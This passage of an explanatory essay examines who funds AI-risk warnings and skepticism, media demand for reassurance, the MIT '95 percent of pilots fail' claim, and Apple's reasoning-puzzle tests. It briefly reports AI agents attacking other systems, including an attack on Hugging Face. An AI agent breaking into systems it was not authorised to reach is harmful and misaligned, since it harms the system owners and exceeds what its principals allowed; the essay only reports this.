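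The pro-regulation side was just as willing to run advertisements about subjects other than AI risk. One for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's promise that she "will never let you down". In a pro-Bores commercial that aired during the June debate, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors". Voters learned little about AI risk from advertisements like these, whichever network ran them.

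Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, examines the earlier funding behind warnings about AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she credits three donors with the spread of hundreds of organizations devoted to existential risk from AI: Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Bankman-Fried. She also says the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars from a single cryptocurrency donation in 2021. That is over four times what Leading the Future raised for the midterms, though the institute may spread the money over many years.

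Her account corrects the common assumption that all the money backs reassurance. Five institutes issuing the same warning are weaker evidence than five independent ones if one donor funds them all and chose them because they already agreed with him. Tallinn and Moskovitz were also early investors in Anthropic, so they have had a financial stake in the industry as well as a cause.

But the funding doesn't show that the warnings are insincere, since people who believe AI might kill everyone would naturally spend money on preventing it. Weiss-Blatt has better evidence of politicized alarm. She writes that when the political mood turned toward treating AI as an opportunity, the "doomers" stopped talking about extinction and started talking about national security and "catastrophic dual-use" (the possibility that a useful model could also help someone build a weapon). The change might be opportunism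 or a response to more capable models, since the danger that a model will help an attacker is nearer and easier to test than the danger of superintelligence.

Ng mainly objects to message testing. A British group tested warnings on the public, and he reports that warnings of extinction largely failed, while those about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better. Warnings about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Ng respects people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to organizations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He credits the tip to Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, AI Panic, so the two critics are not fully independent sources.

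Engagious did something similar in the United States when it replaced executives' warnings with the Hugging Face attack. Testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. Health departments test their anti-smoking advertisements, and nobody thinks worse of the evidence on lung cancer because of it. Testing becomes a problem when a group chooses claims for their effect and stops caring whether they are true. The Hugging Face attack happened, so citing it gave listeners better evidence than the executives' warnings had. A group that emphasized data centers' water use because it polled well, while privately considering it trivial, would deserve Ng's criticism.

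Leading the Future would deserve the same criticism, because it chose its subjects for their effect on voters, including a disputed claim about ICE. In his letter, Ng endorses federal limits on state AI laws but doesn't mention the industry's own campaign. He also runs a fund that invests in AI companies, so he is an interested source, like the people he criticizes.

### Where the comparison with tobacco breaks down

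Cigarette companies hid what their scientists told them, whereas AI companies publish much of what frightens people about AI, including test results, accounts of attacks by their own agents and, in Anthropic's case, 93 pages of risk disclosures for investors. In September 2026, Hubinger responded to a resignation by announcing that the company had no plan for the worst danger its product might pose, an admission that nobody at R. J. Reynolds made about cigarettes in 1954.

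Baum's comparison with ExxonMobil fits OpenAI better than the comparison with tobacco does. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company professed doubt in its publicity campaigns. OpenAI's leaders have warned of catastrophe while its president, Greg Brockman, paid for a campaign against the people who take such warnings most seriously. OpenAI says it is independent of the super PAC, though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped to conceive the group. The contradiction is at least public, and Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested over the Bores race, according to NDTV Profit.

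AI executives may still be concealing their views, though in a milder way than tobacco companies did. If Coxon is right that they are more afraid in private than in public, they are publicly understating the danger, as the tobacco companies were.

The state of the science is a larger difference. Tobacco companies disputed a result that several kinds of research supported, from mouse experiments to studies that followed tens of thousands of smokers. No comparable body of evidence exists on whether AI could cause human extinction. Baum himself pointed out that climate projections start from fairly simple physics, while projections about AI have to rely on ideas about intelligence, which is complex. Doubting that superintelligence is coming therefore contradicts no established finding, though confident predictions of doom aren't based on one either.

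This difference is smaller for nearer dangers. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company that denied that AI agents could break into other people's systems would be disputing a documented event, and the comparison to tobacco companies would fit it much better. "AI risk" covers both near and distant dangers, so a single verdict on the comparison is bound to mislead.

Tobacco companies also had a common interest and acted together, but AI companies have paid for opposing campaigns. That division helps outsiders because each side has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations, except those that suit both. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic each benefit if people believe their models are extraordinarily powerful, whatever the companies say about regulation.

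The most important missing evidence is a private document like the 1969 memo. The published record shows who paid and what they bought, but not what they believed. Lawsuits produced much of the tobacco evidence, and the suits that states and nonprofit groups brought against AI developers in 2026 could do the same if they reach the stage where the parties must hand over internal documents. Those documents might show that a company publicly played down a danger it privately considered serious, or warned about one it considered small.

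### How the label can silence honest doubt

Calling an opponent's doubt "politicized" is an effective political move because it lets the speaker avoid answering it. Baum noted that most of the skeptics he discussed had no apparent ties to industry, and that other people could use honest doubt for dishonest ends without the doubter's consent. People can easily abuse that second point to cast suspicion on every skeptic, treating those who take industry money as paid advocates and the rest as unwitting helpers.

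Narayanan and Kapoor could be treated this way because they argue against restricting AI models, a conclusion Andreessen would welcome. But they have published their reasons at length, and a lobby's liking for their conclusion is no evidence about why they hold it.

The word "doomer" serves the same purpose on the other side. Vlasto used it to suggest that ideology drove Bores's supporters. The advertisement about Bankman-Fried encouraged voters to judge a safety law by a criminal who had once given money to the same movement as some of Bores's donors. Weiss-Blatt's advice to reporters is fairer. She wants them to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for it, without denouncing every claim. Reporters could ask Leading the Future the same questions.

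Tobacco research offers an example of how to treat a doubter with a conflict of interest. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that smoking might not cause lung cancer. He suggested that some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to get the disease. Fisher smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. He also had a point, since a correlation can have a hidden common cause.

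In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues answered Fisher with a calculation. Smokers got lung cancer at about nine times the rate of nonsmokers. If a hidden trait explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait. Their answer made the case against cigarettes stronger than it had been before Fisher attacked it. If they had only pointed to his fees, his question would have gone unanswered, which is what the cigarette companies wanted.

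## Does demand for reassurance shape what gets published?

Many people would be glad to hear that AI doesn't work, so doubt about it could spread without a sponsor, whereas cigarette companies had to pay to sustain doubt about the harms of smoking. Suppose an illustrator who fears losing her commissions reads that image generators are a passing fad. She feels better and shares the article. The writer gains subscribers and writes about the subject again, and editors who see the numbers commission similar pieces. Without anyone lying, reassuring articles then multiply faster than the evidence for them.

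Demand for reassurance shapes what gets published only if readers choose articles partly because they welcome the conclusion and publishers respond by supplying more of the same. But readers may not find the news comforting, and writers may ignore what readers want.

### Phony comfort and "AI denialism"

In a December 2024 Platformer essay that divided AI's critics into two camps, Casey Newton popularized the idea that skepticism is comforting. He predicted that people who think AI "is fake and sucks" would see ChatGPT's new $200-a-month subscription only as a desperate search for revenue, and would keep taking "a kind of phony comfort" in the thought that AI might soon disappear. He complained that they fixated on failures, such as a chatbot miscounting the r's in "strawberry", and were oddly uninterested in what the systems did well.

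Newton charges that people take comfort in AI's failures, but he quotes nobody who does, and nearly all his evidence is about what AI can do. The essay's one example of readers shaping coverage suggests that their demand can improve journalism. When Newton asked his subscribers how he should write about AI, they told him to make fewer predictions and report more of what was happening.

Later essays called the same attitude denial. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk finds three kinds of denial in respected news outlets: claims that AI is incompetent, that it is a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them), and that its economic effects will be small. He calls such attempts to play down the change "little more than cope". His main example is a viral *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino,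 who wrote that she found AI gross and had never used ChatGPT.

Tolentino's essay is a poor example of reassurance. She complained that AI hides bias and makes its users lonelier, which would comfort few people. Her readers may have shared the essay because it expressed their disgust. Mounk also admits that articles on AI in his own magazine, Persuasion, often attract surprisingly little attention. If readers are avoiding the whole subject, writers who dismiss AI will struggle to find an audience too.

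Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, made the psychological claim most directly in VentureBeat's *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*. He thinks people are believing the stories they want to hear because they can't bear the idea of machines outthinking them. He calls denial the first stage of grief and describes talk of an AI bubble as a "societal defense mechanism". As evidence that there is no bubble, he cites a Deloitte survey in which 85 percent of organizations had increased their AI investment in 2025. But investment also rises during a bubble, so the survey doesn't rule one out. Ynetnews' *Why even the smartest minds are in denial about AI* makes a similar claim about chief executives and professors, based on the writer's meetings with them.

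In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Emily Bender (2026) replied that people who oppose AI are neither afraid nor engaged in wishful thinking. They organize against data centers, bargain over working conditions and help students see through marketing. Her reply exposes a weakness in the comfort theory, because people who expect AI to vanish soon have little reason to organize against it. A defender of the theory could answer that readers may enjoy an activist's book without becoming activists themselves.

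Bender also rejected a request from Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about uses of AI. Mollick wanted critics to test AI by trying as hard as they could to make it succeed. She said it wasn't her job to test products for technology companies. That is reasonable for someone whose main subject is labor and corporate power, but it means her readers must look elsewhere for evidence about how well the newest systems perform.

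Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026) complains that anyone who calls an opponent a denialist can declare victory without answering them. The journalist Max Read noticed in 2025 that it was hard to tell whom essays about AI denialists were describing. The statistician Nate Silver, who criticized the left's smugness about AI, seemed to be answering two tweets, and Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* named nobody.

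Read's own newsletter is a small piece of evidence against the comfort theory, because he included points that a writer selling only reassurance would have left out. He calls himself an AI skeptic and depends on paying subscribers, but he often finds smug dismissals of AI annoying. In the same article, he told his readers that AI's output had become much more reliable since 2022 and that he found it useful for cleaning up transcripts.

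### Motivated reasoning and the market for excuses

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In a 1990 review, Ziva Kunda concluded that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can justify them in a way that seems reasonable to them. Even a large reward can't make people believe a claim they see no reasonable way to justify.

In *The marketplace of rationalizations*, the philosopher Daniel Williams (2022) argues that if people need reasons before they can believe what they want, and many want the same belief, others can make a living by supplying those reasons, which he calls rationalizations. Producers compete to offer the most convincing ones in return for money, attention or admiration. They may not realize they are supplying rationalizations, and their customers believe they are getting honest information.

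The best rationalizations are often true facts with other facts left out, because an obvious falsehood is useless to people who want to feel justified. Williams cites research which found that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more space to Republican scandals, and those with mostly Republican readers gave more space to Democratic scandals, though every report could have been accurate.

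He distinguishes beliefs people want because they feel good from beliefs people want because of how others will treat them. An illustrator might like to think that AI will fail because the thought calms her. She might also condemn AI because her friends do and would think less of her if she didn't. Only the first motive is a demand for comfort. The second could lead her to welcome frightening news about AI if it made AI companies look bad.

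Williams argues that demand for rationalizations rises when something threatens a cherished belief. If so, the audience for dismissive articles should grow after an impressive new model appears, a prediction that Newton's essay doesn't make. Williams calls his paper speculative, and he developed the theory for political media, where the evidence is much better than it is for AI.

Even in politics, people sometimes read sources they agree with for reasons other than comfort. A teacher who has watched chatbots invent references has a good reason to trust a critic who says they do. Williams accepts that people may sensibly trust sources that match what they already think. He thinks partisans go further, citing experiments in which they gave up money to avoid reading the other side's arguments. No comparable result exists for readers of AI news, and we would need one to tell which readers want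 comfort and which find their sources convincing.

In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students in a laboratory at Boston University, apply Williams's theory to AI's critics. They argue that academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI that they would normally reject, because they fear for their income and status and are angry at technology companies. The group includes itself among the people under pressure, since some members have had to redesign courses because of chatbots. It also suspects that AI executives have been fooled by their own publicity.

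Kumar and colleagues give an example of how a true claim can mislead. Critics often say that a chatbot query uses about ten times as much energy as a Google search. Kumar and colleagues accept the ratio, which uses a 2019 figure for the search, but answer that both amounts are tiny. By their estimate, a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while an average American's total is about 14 tonnes. Which figure readers remember will depend on whether they want to condemn AI or keep using it. Kumar and colleagues consider the industry's growth a stronger argument against AI, but neither figure shows how that growth will affect emissions.

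Most of the criticisms Kumar and colleagues discuss are accusations of theft, pollution and unreliability. Only the charge of unreliability could reassure someone who fears for their job. So they describe a market for reasons to condemn AI, which overlaps with Newton's market for comfort but is not the same. They also admit that explaining why people hold an argument doesn't refute it, and they spend most of their essay on the arguments themselves.

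### How much slant comes from readers?

Economists have studied the same question in newspapers, where they can measure what is printed and who reads it. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) built a model in which readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant stories to please them. The model represents political opinion as a line on which newspapers choose their positions. Readers dislike a newspaper more the further it is from their own position.

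When readers disagree with one another, newspapers take extreme positions so that each can keep its own customers, though someone who read all of them could still piece together an unbiased picture. When readers share a belief, every newspaper slants toward it, and competition lowers the price of news without making it more accurate.

The general public is divided about AI, so a person who reads both Newton and Marcus can use each to correct the other. Members of a threatened profession may largely agree, and a newsletter for illustrators that praised image generators would probably lose subscribers. So would a newsletter that criticized AI to readers who have put their savings into AI shares. Reading a second or third publication aimed at the same group may add little.

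Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured how strongly newspapers respond to their readers. They looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other in the 2005 Congressional Record. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted these phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers, which together had about three quarters of American daily circulation.

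Newspapers that used language typical of Republicans sold better in Republican zip codes than in Democratic ones, even within the same city. Readers' politics accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in slant between newspapers. The owner's identity accounted for about 4 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. On average, newspapers were close to the slant that would have earned them the most money.

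Gentzkow and Shapiro tested whether newspapers were shaping their readers' politics rather than catering to them. They used how often people in each area attended church, which predicts their politics but which a newspaper is unlikely to change, and still found a link between readers' politics and newspapers' slant.

The 20 percent figure is good evidence that publishers respond to demand, but it only describes differences between papers. It can't show how far any paper was from the truth, because the index has no neutral point. If every paper in the country had leaned the same way to please its readers, the method would have missed it, and this is the case where Mullainathan and Shleifer expect competition to fail. The figure also comes from local papers in 2005, when most readers had few alternatives, whereas someone choosing among thousands of newsletters can find a much closer match to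 their views.

### An example with a hundred honest writers

Publishers can respond to demand even if no writer changes what they write. Suppose 100 writers on AI have fixed, sincere opinions. Twenty think AI is a fad, 60 think the evidence is mixed, and 20 think AI is powerful and dangerous. At first each publishes one article a week, so the articles represent each opinion in proportion to the number of writers who hold it.

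Now suppose they have 60,000 readers, half of whom prefer to hear that AI is a fad. Readers divide evenly among the writers they agree with. More readers bring in more money, which buys time to write, so each writer can publish one article a week for every 300 readers.

| Opinion | Writers | Readers who prefer it | Readers per writer | Articles per writer each week | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
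| AI is a fad | 20 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 5 | 50% |
| The evidence is mixed | 60 | 18,000 | 300 | 1 | 30% |
| AI is powerful and dangerous | 20 | 12,000 | 600 | 2 | 20% |

The fifth of writers who think AI is a fad now produce half of the articles, even though every writer is honest. Someone who judged expert opinion by counting articles would conclude that half of the writers think AI is a fad and that few think the evidence is mixed, although most do.

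The size of the effect depends on how many readers choose writers by opinion. If only a fifth do, in the same proportions, and the rest spread themselves evenly over all 100 writers, the "fad" articles make up 26 percent of the total instead of 50, a modest rise from the original 20 percent. The demand argument therefore depends on evidence about how readers choose, which hardly anyone has collected for AI news.

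The table's arithmetic doesn't depend on how well AI works, so it also holds with the labels swapped. If 30,000 readers wanted to hear that AI was powerful and dangerous, alarming articles would make up half the total.

### The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail

The best example of a dismissive claim that spread much more widely than its evidence justified comes from August 2025. NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops networks of AI agents, had produced a report, *The GenAI Divide*. Fortune covered it on 18 August, stating in the headline that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

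Aditya Challapally and his coauthors reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They reported that 80 percent of organizations had looked into general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, 50 percent had run a pilot and 40 percent had put them into use. Sixty percent had evaluated tools built for a specific task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put them into use successfully.

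The famous 95 percent counts every organization outside that last 5 percent as a failure, including those that never tried such a tool. Among organizations that piloted a task-specific tool, 5 in 20 succeeded, a failure rate of 75 percent. Among those that piloted general-purpose chatbots, 40 in 50 went on to use them, so only 20 percent failed. The report's numbers therefore support the claim that most pilots of task-specific tools failed, but not the headline.

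The report also counted a project as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company that had not measured any effect could therefore be grouped with one whose project had collapsed. The researchers warned that their figures came from interviews rather than company accounts and were only directionally accurate. Critics including Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, objected that the report didn't show the data behind its most quoted number.

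The figure spread without those warnings. On 19 August the Nasdaq index fell by about 1.4 percent and Nvidia's shares by about 3.5 percent. Market reporters named the MIT report as one reason, along with Sam Altman's remark a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI. Commentators kept using the figure for months as shorthand for the failure of business AI. Far fewer people repeated the report's finding that employees at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed were using personal chatbots for work.

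This history fits the demand argument in one way. The claim was simple, carried MIT's name, and gave people who already doubted AI a respectable reason to keep doubting. A claim that 75 percent of custom pilots fail would have been closer to the evidence but less exciting to share.

It fits badly in two other ways. First, the claim came from people who promote AI. Challapally and his coauthors argued that existing tools disappoint because they don't remember or learn, and recommended buying agents that do, connected by systems like those NANDA was developing. Second, the people who reacted most visibly were shareholders, for whom it was bad news. The same claim can comfort an illustrator and frighten an investor, so its popularity alone doesn't show that people wanted comfort.

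In his article, which appeared a few months later, Rosenberg cited a McKinsey finding that 20 percent of organizations were already getting tangible value from generative AI. He offered it as proof that the technology works. A skeptic could have reported the same finding as "80 percent see no tangible value". Neither version is false, but they would please different audiences.

### What the news contains and what people click on

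Researchers who have analyzed coverage of AI have mostly found promotion and alarm. If reassurance sold better than anything else, it should be common in that coverage.

Early news coverage of AI tended to be promotional. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60 percent were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the people quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins examined 671 British headlines on AI from the first five months of 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and found that the most common theme was impending danger. Lu Xian and colleagues (2024) looked at nearly 25,000 news articles on generative AI from around the world, published up to late 2023, and found that the tone was mostly neutral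 to positive and that articles about business were the most favorable.

The two studies of the ChatGPT period don't necessarily conflict, since one covers British headlines and the other covers the full text of articles from many countries. But both stop in 2023, before Newton wrote about phony comfort, and tone is a poor measure of the dismissal he was complaining about. An article that calls AI useless and one that calls it deadly would both score as negative. To measure dismissal, coders would have to record each article's claims about AI's abilities separately from its claims about AI's danger.

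Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, a reply to Newton, argues that incentives in technology journalism favor the industry because reporters build their careers by spotting the next big thing and depend on companies for access and stories. The article borrows this account from the journalist Sam Harnett, who described how reporters in the 2010s adopted terms like "sharing economy" from the companies they covered. It adds that Newton came to regret keeping an open mind about cryptocurrency. The findings of Brennen and his colleagues support the general point, although Disconnect's own readers pay for criticism of the technology industry and presumably enjoy it.

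Experiments on headlines test demand more directly. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the share of people who clicked by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it. Because the story was the same and the headlines were assigned at random, the wording must have caused the difference.

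That counts against the view that readers mainly want good news. But when Robertson and colleagues looked at individual emotions, they found that words associated with sadness slightly increased clicks, while words associated with fear slightly reduced them. This doesn't support the conclusion some people have drawn, that fear sells. Upworthy's stories were mostly about social issues and date from 2013 to 2015, so the result may not apply to warnings about extinction.

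A preference for negative headlines also doesn't favor one side of the AI dispute. "AI could kill us all" is a negative headline, and so is "95 percent of AI pilots are failing". A site that chose headlines purely for clicks might run both, but it would be less likely to run one reporting that a product works fairly well and that experts are unsure what happens next.

### Which audiences want which story?

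Axios' *The AI perception bubble*, published in August 2026, describes a 10-person team at Higgsfield, a company that makes AI video tools. The team studies the audiences of the creators Higgsfield works with and writes different instructions for filmmakers, marketers and others. Higgsfield is deliberately fitting its message to what each audience will accept, in this case to promote AI. This is a clear example of the second link of the demand argument.

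Audiences can also punish people who misjudge their attitudes to AI. Viewers accused the YouTuber Hank Green of using ChatGPT to write a script. He denied it, but admitted he had relied on AI too much for research and published a policy limiting his use of it. Creators who went on a luxury retreat paid for by OpenAI also faced criticism. In a Gartner survey that Axios cites, half of American consumers preferred brands that don't use generative AI in advertising and other messages to customers.

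These reactions are hostile to AI, but none is a demand to hear that AI is weak. Green's viewers objected because they thought a machine might have written something they cared about. A creator could please them by condemning AI, without claiming that it was about to disappear.

| Audience | Story it has reason to welcome | Evidence that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, artists and academics who fear for their work | AI works badly or is illegitimate | Kumar and colleagues' account of their own profession, without readership figures |
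| Investors, and managers who have bought AI | AI is improving and will pay for itself | Rising investment, which shows what they believe but not what they like to read |
| People who distrust technology companies | AI is harmful and its makers are reckless | Polls on trust, and the backlashes that Axios describes |
| People who work on AI safety | The danger is real and urgent | Their jobs and donations depend on it, but nobody has measured their reading |
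| General readers | Something has gone wrong | Robertson and colleagues' headline experiments |

Investors may be the most important audience because they have the most to spend. Williams mentions financial investment as a field where people probably want optimistic beliefs and so reward those who supply them. A fund manager who has bought AI shares wants to hear that revenue will keep growing, and a manager who has approved a large software budget wants to hear that it was wise. Rosenberg wrote for such managers when he warned that AI denial was a risk to their companies.

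Read gives an example of how vague optimism can be worth money. The technology site The Information reported on documents showing that OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI, for their contract, as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. Read observed that Altman could benefit directly if journalists used the term loosely and kept announcing that AGI was near.

People on both sides also say that it takes courage to hold their view. The *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose complained of a "social penalty" for taking progress toward AGI seriously, and Kumar and colleagues write that academics who defend AI invite a pile-on. Disconnect's article claims that skeptics are shut out of the conversation and sometimes damage their careers. All of them may be right about the people they know. A belief that loses a professor friends in the humanities might win her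 admirers at a technology conference, so any claim about "what people want to hear" has to specify which people.

### What the demand argument can explain, and how to test it

The argument explains why a claim spreads but doesn't show whether it is true, since people can welcome true claims too. Some people enjoyed hearing that cryptocurrency was mostly worthless, and Newton came to agree with the skeptics. Readers who suspect that a claim is popular for bad reasons can do what critics of the NANDA report did and look up how the number was calculated.

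This explanation also applies equally to every camp. If skeptics attract an audience by offering comfort, then executives attract one by offering investors growth, and safety groups by offering supporters an important cause. Kumar and colleagues accept this for both executives and critics, but Newton's essay applies it to only one side. His own position, that AI is powerful and that serious people have noticed, is as flattering to people who attend AI conferences as dismissal is to those who stay away.

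A larger problem is that the argument fits any outcome, so no outcome is a reason to believe it. If Marcus has many readers, its defenders can say those readers want comfort. If a skeptical writer has few, they can say people are too deep in denial to think about AI at all, as Mounk's remark about his magazine might suggest. If Bender denies being in denial, a determined defender can treat that as a symptom.

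In polls, most Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. This is evidence against the idea that demand for reassurance strongly shapes what the public believes. That demand could still matter within particular professions, and it could influence beliefs about AI's abilities more than beliefs about its danger.

Better tests are possible, and none would be very expensive. A news site could randomly assign headlines, as Upworthy did, so that visitors see the same article about a mixed result under a headline stressing failure, danger or success. It would also ask visitors what they do for a living. If the demand argument is right, people in threatened jobs will prefer the headline about failure more than other people do. If everyone prefers it equally, ordinary negativity is enough to explain the result.

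An experiment could test whether people choose dismissive articles about AI for comfort or because they trust the writers. Researchers would let participants choose an article about AI, then quiz them on what current systems can do. They would tell half the participants in advance that correct answers would earn money. If illustrators usually chose dismissive articles but switched to other sources when they were paid for accuracy, they had been reading for comfort. If they kept choosing the same writers, they probably considered those writers the most reliable, and Newton's diagnosis would be wrong about them.

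Researchers could use newsletter companies' records to learn whether audiences change writers' opinions or only choose among writers. They could follow a few hundred people who began writing about AI before they had many subscribers, and code each article for its claims about capability and danger. If writers' opinions stay fixed while the dismissive writers gain subscribers fastest, audiences are choosing writers who already held those opinions. If opinions drift toward whatever attracted the most recent subscribers, the writers are less independent than they think. If dismissive writers gain subscribers no faster than the rest, even in the weeks after an impressive new model is released, demand for reassurance isn't shaping much of what gets published.

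## Capability tests and the limits read into them

The claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail became famous because a headline presented a narrow count as a judgment on business AI in general. The same thing happens to careful tests of what AI can do. A test measures how certain models did on certain tasks at a certain date, with the tools, time and money the testers allowed. People who repeat the result tend to leave out those conditions and state it as a general claim about AI.

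A model can fail a test for reasons other than being unable to do the task. The test may be faulty, for instance because a question has no right answer. The setup may also cut the model's answer short or give it no way to keep track of earlier steps. Successes need the same scrutiny, since a model that looks up an answer can get the same credit as one that works it out.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known recent claim of failure, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out long working before they answer. They used puzzles because they could adjust the difficulty, and because models may have seen the answers to published mathematics tests. As a sign of this, they noted that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, while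 people scored higher.

In Tower of Hanoi, one of the four puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on a smaller one. The player swaps two rows of checkers in Checker Jumping and rearranges stacks of blocks in Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is present.

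The team analyzed 25 attempts by each model at each size of puzzle. They let the main models write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs read and write. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, and sometimes better. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they wrote out less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the researchers put the solution method in the instructions, the models failed at about the same size.

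The paper's title suggests that the models only appear to think, and its conclusion says that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". But the paper also describes puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". A reader who remembers the title will take away a much larger claim than the experiment supports.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that the Apple team had marked models as failing some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, not everyone can get across. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a re-examination published in July, confirmed the error.

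Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles from a revised version and answered that accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. This is a good answer, because the impossible puzzles made the failure look larger but can't explain why the models failed solvable ones.

River Crossing also gives an example of a limit in principle. Mathematicians can prove that no solver, however clever, can get six pairs across in a boat for three. The Apple team had no such proof about reasoning models. They found that several models from one period failed in similar ways, which is some evidence of a shared weakness but can't establish that later models will have it.

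### How many disks fit in 64,000 tokens?

Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. To move N disks, a player moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks need 2^N − 1 moves.

The table assumes Lawsen's figure of 10 tokens a move. The last column gives the chance of a perfect list if a model got one move in 100 wrong at random, an error rate chosen only for illustration.

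| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000 limit | Chance of a perfect list at one error per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | Less than 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | Practically zero |

A list of moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the models' limit, but a list for 13 takes about 82,000, which does not. A failure at 13 disks is therefore not evidence about their reasoning, and the Apple team removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the list took up at most 4 percent of the limit. The limit could explain those failures only if the models used nearly all their tokens working out the answer,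 and the team reports that the models mostly stayed well below the limit.

Lawsen first assumed that models write out the full list at every step, which would have used up their tokens at about the size where they failed. After commenters objected that models don't do this, he corrected the calculation and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He then argued that models choose to stop early, citing one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

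That could explain answers that break off, but not answers that contain wrong moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a retest that October with a limit of 30,000 tokens. No answer reached the limit, and the researchers concluded that it was not the main problem.

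The apparent collapse in accuracy may have a more ordinary cause than a barrier to reasoning or a decision to stop. As the last column of the table shows, a model that makes small errors at a steady rate will do fairly well with five disks and almost always fail with ten. But this can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple tested, was nearly perfect with five disks, which is better than the assumed error rate allows, and it went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. The models seem to have had a real weakness in carrying out long, exact procedures that got worse as the puzzles got longer.

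Lawsen then asked several models for a short computer program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for a firm result. The program is also a standard exercise that the models had probably seen in training.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves, just as a teacher might set an exam in integration by hand knowing that software can find the answers. That is a legitimate test, but it measures a narrower ability than most people mean by reasoning. A person who had to write out all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere, and nobody would conclude that the person couldn't reason. What an AI agent can do with a computer is a better guide to the harm it could do than what it can do unaided, because agents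 have computers to use.

Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026's leading models on the Apple puzzles. Testing them would be cheap and would help show whether the limit the paper found was temporary or more lasting. If these models also fail at eight disks, the Apple team's suspicion of a barrier will look much stronger, but if they can solve twelve, the weakness was temporary.

### One example or a class of errors?

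Retesting the same puzzle can show that an LLM has improved on that example, but not that it no longer makes that general class of errors. In his 2024 reply to Casey Newton, Marcus accused him of confusing the two. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published examples in 2020 of GPT-3 failing at physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Newer models could answer those examples, but Marcus suspected that the examples had been in their training data, and he said that none of the underlying weaknesses was close to robustly solved.

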